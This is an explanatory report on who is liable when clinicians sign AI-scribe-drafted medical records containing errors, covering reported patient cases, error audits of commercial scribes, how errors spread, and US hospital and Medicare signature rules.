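# Responsibility for errors in AI-drafted records that a person has signed

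## How people came to sign records they did not write

A doctor's signature turns a clinical note into an official record, whoever wrote it. A lawyer's signature does the same for a court filing, and a police officer's for an incident report. Software now writes some of the text that people in all three professions sign. When that text is wrong, the signer, the signer's employer, the company that sold the software, or several of them together may have to answer for it in court or before a professional regulator. Medicine has the fullest rules and evidence on responsibility for these errors, partly because, long before AI, doctors were already signing notes that other people had typed.

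Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, agreed to let an AI system document her first appointment with a urologist. After kidney stone surgery in March 2026, she read the letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor. It described her as microdosing psychedelic mushrooms and named this as a possible cause of earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared the letter would harm her claim. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter, but could not establish how the error had occurred. Gefen (2026) retells the case in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, based on a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC.

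Green found the error herself, and nobody has reported that another doctor acted on it. In London, someone apparently did rely on a false entry. A healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening in 2025, although he had no diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the diagnosis to an AI-written summary in his file. The summary listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina at around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". According to a health service representative, a member of staff had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, then got distracted and saved the original version. This tool summarised documents and did not listen to a consultation, and the reviewer was a records summariser, not a doctor. Still, a person checked the text, and the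 false diagnoses went into the file anyway.

The signer is usually the first to be held responsible for an error in an AI-drafted record, but is seldom the only party who can be liable. *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) reports that in the United States, the physician who signs an AI-drafted note is liable in nearly every scenario, and the vendor is not. This is the view of legal commentators, who are applying an older doctrine about physicians' responsibility for errors they could have caught to new software. In England, guidance from NHS England, last edited in May 2026, requires staff to check the notes before filing them and makes staff responsible for their accuracy. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2025) likewise makes clinicians responsible for using the tools safely.

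Others may share responsibility with the person who signed. In June 2025, English health service managers wrote to family doctors (GPs) about software that fell short of national standards, and placed liability with the individual user or the practice, according to *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026). This wording leaves much room for dispute over which of them is liable. Vendors usually write contracts that limit their liability for documentation errors, but such a contract binds the practice that agreed to it and generally not the injured patient.

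### Four ways of making a record

Doctors have handed over the writing of records in stages. The arrangements below differ in how much of the work the signer gives up and in what remains afterwards to check the draft against. The draft is the text as a typist, scribe or software produced it, before the signer changes or approves it.

| Method | Who hears the speech | Who chooses the words | Who can check the draft against the source |
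|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation to a typist | The typist, from a recording of the clinician alone | The clinician | The typist, by replaying the recording; the clinician, mostly from memory |
| Speech recognition | Software, from the clinician's voice alone | The clinician, though the software picks between similar sounds | The clinician, often on screen moments after speaking |
| Human scribe | The scribe, who follows the whole visit | The scribe | The scribe and the clinician, from memory |
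| AI scribe | Software, from everyone within range of the microphone | Software | The clinician, from memory and from any transcript or audio that the system keeps |

The clinician dictates the note or letter into a recorder after the patient has left. A typist plays it back with a headset and a foot pedal, and can rewind to check a doubtful word, then returns the typed text for the clinician to read and sign. The typist may mishear the name of a drug, but the clinician has already decided what the note should cover and how to word it, and the patient's voice is not on the recording.

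Speech recognition software took over the typist's job. The clinician still composes the note by dictating it, and the program converts the speech into the most probable written words. The text often appears on screen at once, so the clinician can compare it with what he or she just said. Some hospitals add a human editor, who listens to the recording and corrects the text before the clinician signs it.

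With a human scribe, the doctor gives up composing the note as well. The scribe follows the conversation, in the room or over a remote link, and writes the note from it. A scribe can see a patient point to the left knee and can ask the doctor about anything unclear. Normally nobody records the visit, so afterwards the draft can be checked only against two people's memories. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, repeat an earlier author's point that no one systematically collects data on clinical errors arising from medical scribes. Human scribes remain the natural comparison in emergency medicine, where Marquis, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Ambient Scribe Technology Experiences Among Emergency Physicians*, asked 16 physicians to compare AI scribe software with in-person scribes and with writing notes unaided.

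An AI scribe, also called an ambient scribe, is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps. A microphone picks up voices and background noise, and the device turns the sound into numbers. Speech recognition converts these into a transcript, and further processing assigns each stretch of speech to the doctor, the patient or someone else. A language model (a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next) then writes the note from the transcript, following instructions about format. Each step uses only the output of the previous one. If the doctor notices a tremor but does not mention it aloud, the software has no record of it. If the software attributes the doctor's question to the patient, the note may present the question as something the patient reported.

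Some drafting software uses more than the conversation. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026) examines Abridge, a widely used American product, in a network of six hospitals. Abridge also draws on earlier visit notes and diagnoses already in the patient's file. A detail that nobody mentioned during the visit may therefore be an invention, or it may be an old entry, right or wrong, that the software has carried forward. To find out which, a signer needs to check the file as well as the transcript.

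In principle, someone signing an AI-drafted note has better means of checking it than someone signing a human scribe's note. Abridge displays the transcript beside the draft, and a doctor who highlights a phrase in the note can see the passage it came from. But the transcript is also machine-generated, so a misheard word will look the same in both places, and only the audio or someone's memory can expose it. The network that Aslim and colleagues studied kept audio and transcripts for only 30 days, while a lawsuit about the note could easily come years later.

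Patients can also check the text if they get to see it. KFF Health News describes a patient in Pennsylvania whose doctor showed her the AI summary at the end of a 30-minute visit. She could read the note again at home on the patient portal. A patient also caught the mushroom error by reading the record.

Leung and colleagues place all this on a scale that other researchers proposed in 2018. In the first stage, people write records using tools such as dictation and templates. In the middle stage, AI helps turn conversations into summaries. In the last, software handles documentation by itself and involves a human only for exceptions. In 2025, Leung and colleagues judged that medicine had been moving firmly into the middle stage for about three years. A doctor at that stage mainly edits the record but signs it as if still its author.

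### What people do with a signed record

The first use of the record is treatment. The next clinician often has no access to the original conversation and works from the note, as Green's family doctor would have done. If the note leaves out something relevant that was said or done, the omission can mislead that clinician as badly as an invented detail, and is harder to notice.

The second is payment. In the United States, the note supports the billing code for a visit, and billed services count toward a measure of output that often helps set a physician's bonus. Aslim and colleagues found that access to the AI scribe raised this measure by about 20 percent per physician per month. Doctors saw more patients and billed about three more visits a month at the two highest levels of complexity. The researchers attribute the increase in complex visits to fuller notes of care that doctors actually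 gave. They may well be right, but an insurer or auditor checking a particular case has to start from the note, so its accuracy matters to people who never meet the patient. Health systems are also watching how the tools affect payment. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared revenue, patient volumes and denied insurance claims between doctors who had adopted the tools and doctors who had not.

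The University of Wollongong's *Some clinicians are using AI to write health records* describes health records as legal documents that can matter in insurance claims and legal actions, which is why Green worried about her compensation. Sarah Matt, a practising physician, described to Shryock a hypothetical case in which a doctor glances at a draft and approves it, and two years later the note turns up in a malpractice case with a detail that nobody discussed. By then the vendor may have gone out of business. Kuhn points out that audio, transcripts, earlier drafts and metadata can survive outside the medical record and become relevant in litigation. A surviving transcript could clear a doctor whose note is under attack, or prove that the disputed words were never spoken.

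### How many doctors use AI scribes

In recent surveys, 14 to 40 percent of doctors used AI for documentation, depending on the country, the question and the sample. In the United States, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 28 percent used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, a broader category than AI scribes, up from 21 percent in 2024. Doximity, an online network for doctors, asked about voice-based documentation tools, including AI scribes, and found that 29 percent used them in January 2026, up from 20 percent in April 2025. In Australia, 40 percent of respondents to a November 2025 survey by the college of general practitioners regularly used AI scribes, according to Gefen, up from 22 percent in August 2024.

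Estimates of how many British GPs use the tools vary widely. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that 14 percent of 1,003 GPs were using them in August 2025. Derksen and colleagues found that 40 percent of 598 GPs used them, on average in 60 percent of their consultations. Neither number is a safe estimate for British general practice as a whole, because nearly three quarters of the second group were under 45 and both surveys recruited online, where doctors who like new software may be more likely to respond. Some of the gap may also reflect real growth in use.

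Uptake can be much higher when an employer supplies the software. Shryock reports that roughly 70 percent of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco use an AI scribe. In the hospital network that Aslim and colleagues studied, nearly every eligible physician had tried one within fourteen months. Physicians kept the AI-generated note in only 29 percent of recorded sessions, but when they did, they left 80 to 90 percent of the text unchanged. This does not prove that they read carelessly, since a good draft needs little editing, but it does mean that the software wrote most of the words in those notes they signed.

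Many doctors have chosen an AI scribe without much help from an employer. Among the current users Derksen and colleagues surveyed, 63 percent gave a colleague's recommendation as a reason for their choice, and only 26 percent said that their practice had commissioned the tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted 27 products in use in the English health service, none of them regulated as a medical device. Doctors are aware of the legal risk. Of the British GPs who had given up AI scribes, 28 percent cited medicolegal and liability issues. Physicians in the American Medical Association survey ranked a clear liability framework first among seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI.

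### Four routes to responsibility

A person or company may face any of four kinds of legal liability for a bad record. Each kind has a different purpose and requires different proof, and a single error can lead to several at once.

A negligence claim is a lawsuit for compensation, which American lawyers call malpractice when it is against a doctor. The injured person has to show that the signer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonable member of the profession would do in the same circumstances) and thereby caused harm. A wrong note alone is not enough. Green's urologist corrected the letter, and on the reported facts it would be hard to name a loss that a court could compensate. She would have a much better case if an insurer had stopped her payments because of the letter. No malpractice ruling on an AI-scribed note has become public so far. The Californian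 patients who have sued health systems over AI scribes complain that the systems recorded them without consent.

Someone other than the signer may owe damages. Under vicarious liability, an employer is responsible for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the patient had brought a claim over the London summary, it would most naturally have been against the practice. Under product liability, a manufacturer or seller is responsible for harm that a defective product causes, in many cases without proof that the company was careless. American lawyers still dispute whether software that writes notes counts as a product.

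The law can penalise false statements even when no patient is injured. The best-known American example in medicine is the False Claims Act, a federal statute that penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lying, but not honest mistakes. A doctor who signs notes without reading them and bills from them could be at risk if a note records an examination that never happened.

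Professional discipline concerns the signer's fitness to practise. State medical boards in the United States and the General Medical Council in the United Kingdom can warn doctors, restrict what they may do, or take away their right to practise. They do not award compensation, so they do not judge a case by the patient's financial loss. The University of Wollongong notes that clinicians must also keep good records to stay registered. A doctor who habitually signs drafts unread could therefore be brought before a regulator even if none of those drafts had hurt anyone.

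## What goes wrong between speech and the finished record

An AI scribe can introduce errors when it converts speech to text, identifies who was speaking, or writes the note. Whether a doctor should have caught an error before signing depends partly on how easy it was to notice. Some errors are so odd that a reader notices them immediately. Others are false statements that read like ordinary clinical sentences, and omissions leave nothing on the page to notice.

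### Misheard words and the wrong speaker

In an Amsterdam cardiology clinic, an AI scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, remark that no human scribe would have made the first mistake. A cardiologist would probably notice either one, but substitutions that still make medical sense are more dangerous. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, software changed "upper right canine" to "upper left canine", an error that could lead a dentist to extract the wrong tooth.

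*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found similar swaps in notes from three commercial AI scribes. One note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Another listed cetirizine, an antihistamine, instead of Cetraben, a skin moisturiser. A reader cannot tell from the finished note whether the software misheard the name or changed it while writing.

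*Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* (Nolan and Burke, 2026) measured the early stages on their own by comparing machine transcripts of 12 practice consultations with transcripts that a physician had typed by hand. Medical students played the doctor and trained actors played the patient. The software was NotebookLM, a general-purpose Google product, not a commercial AI scribe. It dropped or replaced 73 words in an average consultation of 2,226. Most of these errors were harmless, but about 19 per consultation changed the meaning, and 8 of those involved medical terms. The software got words such as atorvastatin, lisinopril and troponin wrong, and telling it which medical terms to expect did not help.

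The software got 7.2 percent of the patients' words wrong and 1.9 percent of the students'. Doctors can usually remember their own advice better than a patient's exact answer, so the less reliable part of the transcript is also harder to check from memory. The study used a single scenario, three actors and a ceiling microphone, so its exact rates may not hold for a phone on a desk. Better audio reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Accuracy may also vary between groups of patients. Kuhn cites research on home visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients.

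An interpreter can make a mistake before the software processes the speech. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations containing scripted interpreter errors, and more than half of the errors appeared in the scribes' notes. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language has little chance of spotting such an error, even with the full transcript.

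The software also has to assign each stretch of speech to a person. Nolan and Burke counted about 15 errors per consultation in marking where one speaker stopped and the other began, and 5 of these changed the meaning. If the doctor asks about black stools and the software attributes the words to the patient, a routine question becomes a reported symptom of internal bleeding. Having more people in the room creates more chances for error. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, who used Abridge. Some had seen drafts that attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in about a different patient's chemotherapy orders, and the discussion appeared in the draft. Every word in such a passage may be correct, so a signer who reads only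 for strange words will miss the error.

### From transcript to note

The language model writes the note by selecting, shortening and rearranging material from the transcript, and it can lose important information in doing so. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. Clinicians at Irvine often had to add symptoms that patients had denied when asked. If the note leaves out that the patient denied chest pain, it may later look as if the doctor never asked.

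Some omissions occur because nobody said the relevant thing aloud. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video to the audio removed almost all omissions.

Invented details often appear where the recording is inaudible. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the AI scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin. A doctor who trusted that entry might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another product recorded a patient's inaudible name as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. In the cases Fox and colleagues confirmed, the software filled the gap with a specific detail instead of marking it as unknown. They did not count how often it handled a gap correctly.

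A model can also make tentative statements sound certain. Doctors at Irvine reported calling a diagnosis possible and then finding it stated as established in the draft. Fox and colleagues found a heart tracing (ECG) recorded as done when the patient still had to book it, and a choice between two antibiotics recorded as two prescriptions.

One mistake did not fit the published categories of AI scribe error. A doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, then immediately corrected the plan to a wrist brace. Two products recorded that the patient had received the splint. The software did not invent the splint, since the doctor had mentioned it, but it recorded a withdrawn plan as treatment given. All the examples came from this one consultation, so they cannot show how common the error is. Clinicians at Irvine described a similar problem, in which a draft might keep the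 first version of a patient's story unless somebody explicitly restated the correction.

### When a transcriptionist read the draft first

Before AI scribes, many hospitals had a second person correct the speech recognition software's text before the doctor saw it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of those corrections in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*. They compared each version of 217 notes, dictated in 2016 by 144 doctors at two American health care organisations, with a careful new transcript of the audio. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or litigation.

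| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors in all 217 notes | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text from the software | 7.4 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist's review | 0.4 | 41 | 32 |
| After the doctor's review and signature | 0.3 | 21 | 17 |

Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by more than 90 percent, and doctors then cut the remainder by roughly half. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the only errors left for them were ones a professional had already missed. But they also missed some easy ones. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a marked blank for the doctor to fill, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note had "grown mass" where the doctor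 had dictated "groin mass".

Zhou and colleagues warned that errors might increase if hospitals left all the editing to clinicians who had no time to do it properly. They cited a study in which 23 percent of breast imaging reports made with speech recognition contained major errors, compared with 4 percent of those dictated conventionally. AI scribes usually do leave all the editing to the doctor, because the draft goes straight to them. The doctor may lack the recording and the dedicated checking time that a transcriptionist had, and has to find the easy errors as well as the hard ones.

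The figure of 7.4 errors per 100 words is too old to estimate the error rate of current software, and it describes dictation, not conversation. The kind of error has also changed. Much of the raw text in 2016 was visibly wrong, with "cereal" for "serial" and "driving an Academy" for "driving a Camry". A language model writes smooth prose whether or not the content is right, and Kuhn points out that this fluency can discourage people from checking a draft as carefully as it needs.

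### An audit of three AI scribes

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published the most detailed independent count of errors in commercial AI scribes. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed products. Fifty-seven were British primary care consultations between real doctors and actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565.

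AI models did most of the checking. One model searched every note repeatedly for particular kinds of error and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It discarded those it considered unimportant and passed the remaining 5,898 to a panel of two models from different developers. Both had the full transcript and were told to reject any candidate if there was a defensible reason to do so. A third model settled disagreements. The panel confirmed 618 findings, but different searches often found the same error, so these correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3 percent.

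The most striking errors came from telephone consultations. In ten consultations where the transcript made clear that nobody had examined the patient, two of the products described findings from a physical examination. During one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included an examination section describing the rash. A later reader would assume a doctor had seen the rash, and an insurer might assume the examination was part of the service it was paying for.

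All three products made errors, in between 21 and 42 percent of their notes. These figures don't rank the products fairly, because two listened to audio while the third received a written transcript. None had access to the patient's file, which in a real clinic might have supplied the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8 percent. Fox and colleagues had no doctors' notes from the same consultations, so they could not say whether the software did worse than people.

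The researchers worked at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they had a commercial interest in showing that AI scribes need evaluation. They did not use Composo's products to measure the errors. They published their prompts, findings and supporting evidence from the transcripts, but not the notes, which limits what outsiders can verify.

Human checks gave the findings some support. A physician among the researchers reviewed 21 confirmed findings, unlabeled and mixed with rejected candidates, and upheld 20. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study upheld all 12 confirmed findings she saw. But the two reviewers also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The panel may have been very strict, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that these small samples cannot settle the question.

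### Why error rates differ so much

To test how much the result depended on strictness, Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 of the notes again. They gave one of the panel's models the same candidates and evidence, but with a more lenient instruction. It was to accept any error, even a minor or arguable one, that a sensible reviewer would fix before filing the note. The model accepted 79 percent of the candidates, compared with 9.3 percent under the strict instruction. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28 percent under the original panel to 97 percent.

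Whether text under the wrong heading counts as an error depends on how strict the reviewer is. The panel confirmed only 4 percent of these candidate errors, since a strict reviewer can usually defend the placement if the information is still somewhere in the note. The lenient reviewer accepted 88 percent, because a careful doctor would probably move the text. The choice of model mattered too. The panel's other model, working alone under the strict instruction, flagged 55 percent of the notes.

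None of these percentages is the true error rate. Before signing, a doctor should ask whether anything in the record needs correcting, which is closer to the lenient instruction. The strict instruction is closer to what an injured patient's lawyer would want to show, that the error has no reasonable defence. A vendor that advertises a low error rate may have used the strict instruction, and a buyer cannot tell from the percentage alone.

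Error rates also depend on the unit counted. Reported rates of invented content in medical summaries range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who asked 50 doctors to check notes sentence by sentence in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to assess drafts from their own visits in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared quality scores for notes by software and by clinicians rather than counting errors, as described in UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

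| Study | Notes examined | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three products | Notes with at least one confirmed error | 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 drafts from real visits | Notes with each type of error | Omissions in 18%, inventions in 11.5%, wrongly included or misattributed remarks in 9.3% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 450 notes from simulated consultations | Sentences | 1.47% of note sentences invented; 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
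| Reddy and colleagues | Notes on five simulated visits, by 11 products and 18 clinicians | Quality points out of 50 | Clinicians scored higher on every visit |

Asgari and colleagues found 191 invented sentences in 450 notes, or about four for every ten notes. Their error rates look small beside the others, but they are rates per sentence, and a note has many sentences. They rated 44 percent of the inventions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 17 percent of the omissions. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84, so a signer who looked only for invented facts would miss most of the major errors.

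Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, a London company that has its own note-writing product, and tested only GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Their average also combines results from good and bad set-ups. When they had the model list the facts from the transcript before writing, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 in a set of 25 notes. With their best instructions, major omissions fell to zero in a set of the same size. A hospital may therefore change its error rate by changing its note template, even if it keeps the same vendor.

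Taylor and colleagues studied drafts from real visits at the University of California, Davis, in the summer of 2024. The physicians judged that 19 of the 356 drafts, about 5 percent, contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. The physicians had volunteered to try the software and could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate may be higher. But they knew what had happened in the room and what they would have written themselves, which no outside reviewer does.

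Most audits find that omissions are the most common error. Fox and colleagues compared their audit with four others. In those that counted errors, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of the total, against 23 percent in the Fox audit. The Fox panel confirmed about a quarter of the suspected inventions but only 6 percent of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can easily prove a wrong dose from a transcript but has to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. The panel also tended to excuse an omission if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4 percent of notes, close to the 18 percent that Taylor and colleagues reported.

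Unlike the other counts, the study by Reddy and colleagues compared software with clinicians. Both wrote notes from the same recordings, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or software had written them. The widest gap was in a case of acute back pain, where clinicians averaged 43.8 points and the software 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. The gaps were larger in visits with background noise or masks. However, the clinicians were not treating patients while they wrote, so they may have taken more care than they could in a busy clinic. The scoring scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite an older study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note hardly agreed.

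The comparison also covered only drafts. Taylor N. Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow in Oregon, told the medical publication Federal Practitioner, in comments The Hospitalist also carried, that researchers had not yet studied the edited note that goes into the patient's file. The number of errors in signed notes depends on how many the reviewers catch, which an error rate for drafts does not measure.

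### How a signed error spreads

Once a doctor signs a note, other people and programs start to use it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how a small error can grow. A wrong dose is carried into the next medication list. If the note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it. If it omits the reason for a treatment, a later doctor may continue the treatment without knowing why it began. Referral letters, billing codes, disease registries and AI-written summaries can all draw on the same note.

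Copying was common long before AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found 54 to 78 percent of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. Repetition can make an error more convincing. A doctor who sees the same false allergy in five notes may think five people confirmed it separately, when four of them copied the first note.

Software that reads the patient's file can spread existing errors into new records faster. Meijer and de Jong found access to the file useful because, if a patient mentioned only a "diuretic", the software could find the prescription and write furosemide 20 mg once daily. If that prescription is wrong, the doctor who signs the new note approves the error a second time, and it becomes harder to tell who first approved it.

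Errors in a note can also spread through billing. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues that they edited drafts partly to support the codes they billed. A neurosurgeon said that an insurer might approve an operation only if the history showed a certain number of weeks of physical therapy. Surgery could be delayed if the draft left out that therapy, and an insurer could approve an operation that didn't meet its criteria if the draft invented it. If the software records a possible diagnosis as definite, the diagnosis may also be turned into a code, which can't show the doctor's doubt. Correcting the note later does not automatically correct the claim, the referral letter or the copies.

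Researchers have not yet measured how often errors from AI scribes spread in this way. Sorin and Klang offer an argument and hypothetical examples, and call for studies that follow errors from the visit through every later use of the note. Zhou and colleagues looked for later traces of the words missing from signed notes and found none. Still, a single error that spreads can be fatal, as in the American case of a patient who died after a transcription error changed an insulin dose.

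## What a signature on a medical record certifies

Other clinicians and insurers trust a note because a responsible professional has signed it. The signature certifies different things under different rules. American hospitals follow a federal regulation on authentication, Medicare has separate signature rules for paying claims, and a few states have passed laws about human review of AI output. Most of these rules make the signer vouch for the text but require very little evidence that the signer read it.

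### The American hospital rule

The regulation, 42 CFR 482.24, is a condition of participation, a standard that a hospital must meet to take part in Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and enforces these conditions. Paragraph (b) requires hospitals to keep accurately written records. Paragraph (c)(1) requires every entry to be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated, and only the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service may authenticate it. Neither a human scribe nor software provides or evaluates the service, so the clinician must authenticate the entry.

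The definition of authentication comes from the guidance for surveyors, the inspectors who check hospitals, not from the regulation itself. Under CMS's *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), a hospital must have a method that makes each author take a specific action to verify that an entry is their own, or one they are responsible for, and that it is accurate. A doctor can therefore authenticate a note that someone else drafted, but must still verify its accuracy.

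Omissions matter under this rule too. The guidance treats a record as complete if it identifies the patient, supports the diagnosis, justifies the treatment, documents the results and helps the next clinician continue the care. A note that leaves out the diagnosis the doctor gave could be incomplete even if every sentence in it is correct. But although the guidance requires the entry to be complete, the author's specific action has to verify only that it is accurate. A hospital that wants its doctors to check for omissions would do well to require this in its own policy.

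This wording of the guidance dates from June 2009. CMS revised the appendix again in September 2025 (*Revisions to Hospital – Appendix A of the State Operations Manual*, 2025), so a hospital drafting a policy on AI scribes should take the exact words from the current version. The regulation itself has been more stable, and paragraph (c)(1) read the same in the 2020 edition of the federal code as in the 2009 guidance. The paragraph does not mention AI, but nothing in its wording excludes AI scribes, and Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, treats it as applying to them. The regulation does not cover a doctor in a private office, but Medicare's payment rules and state law still apply.

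### No signing in advance and no approval by silence

The guidance forbids auto-authentication, which means treating an entry as approved even though the signer could not review it, or because the signer did not object in time. Each part of the ban has an obvious counterpart in AI drafting.

A practitioner cannot authenticate an entry that nobody has transcribed yet. A surgeon who dictates an operation report and signs it electronically before the typist starts knows what he or she said, but not what the typist will write. Likewise, if a hospital set its AI scribe to attach the doctor's signature as soon as it finished a draft, the doctor would have approved the note before there was anything to read.

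A practitioner also may not authenticate an existing entry that the system cannot display. If a doctor's phone lists a note by the patient's name but cannot open it, approving the note from the phone does not count as authentication. But this part of the ban concerns whether the practitioner can review the entry, so its wording does not clearly apply when a doctor could open the full note with one click but signs from the list instead.

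The hospital must also be able to determine that the practitioner authenticated the entry after it was created, so the signature needs its own date and time even if the document is already dated and timed. A note might carry the time of the visit, 10:15, although the doctor signed it at 18:40. An electronic system meets the requirement if it automatically prints the date and time at which the doctor reviewed the transcription. In practice, the printed review time is probably only the time at which the doctor opened the note or clicked a button. The hospital must also show how it prevents anyone from altering an entry after authentication. A program that rewrote a note the doctor had already approved would break that rule.

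Under the guidance, failure to disapprove an entry within a set period does not authenticate it. A hospital therefore cannot adopt a rule that AI drafts become final if the doctor does not object within 72 hours, however many reminders it sends.

The guidance also bars doctors from delegating a stamp or authentication code to another individual, so a doctor cannot give a scribe the password and ask the scribe to sign. Even if software does not count as an "individual", an entry that a program signed by itself would fail because its author would have taken no specific action.

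The guidance already covers some text that the signer did not write, and it does not require a signature on every sentence. Preprinted order sets are standard lists of tests and treatments for a common condition. On paper, the practitioner signs, dates and times the last page, signs or initials each page with a selection or change, and initials every change. In an electronic set that forms a single document, one signature covers everything. The initials on paper are weak evidence of attention, but they show that someone turned to those pages. An electronic set has no such marks, and neither does an AI-drafted note that the doctor accepts unchanged.

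### What Medicare needs before it pays

The companies that review Medicare claims under contract with CMS use a different manual and check signatures for narrower purposes. Section 3.3.2.4, as revised by CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024), lists two purposes, which are to satisfy a specific requirement in a statute, regulation or coverage policy and to resolve doubts about whether a document is genuine. If neither applies, the reviewer must disregard a missing or illegible signature and examine whether the record supports the claim.

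Under the same section, a human scribe does not have to sign or date the note. By signing, the treating clinician "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided". The manual adds that "this type of practitioner concurrence" is also necessary when a practice uses AI to transcribe entries. This sentence took effect on 17 January 2025. The May 2024 version, CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), has the passage on scribes but not the sentence on AI.

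Many doctors will have learned of the AI rule from a fact sheet dated July 2025, by which time the rule had been in the reviewers' manual for six months. CMS's *MLN Connects Newsletter for September 4, 2025* (2025) announced that the agency had added information on artificial intelligence, stamped signatures and attestations to the sheet. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, the sheet requires a physician or other qualified practitioner to sign medical records transcribed by another party, including AI or dictation software. *Signature Requirements*, from ACHC, which accredits health care providers, reproduces the list of changes, including the addition of AI.

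It also slightly extended an old principle. ACEP, the American College of Emergency Physicians, quotes an earlier fact sheet that required the doctor to sign "regardless of who writes a medical record entry". CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), the edition before AI was added, told doctors they did not need to document who had transcribed an entry. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* says the AI scribe is essentially invisible to payers, who look for documentation of what happened at the visit.

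Two phrases in the manual are open to argument. The clinician affirms that the note "adequately documents" the care, which is slightly different from verifying that the note is accurate. A note with a wrong family history might still document the care adequately for payment purposes. The manual's sentence on AI refers to transcription, but an AI scribe chooses what to include and how to word it. The reference to transcription suggests that the drafters had dictation in mind more than ambient listening, but a doctor could hardly use it to avoid signing, since the older rule already covers human scribes who choose the words themselves.

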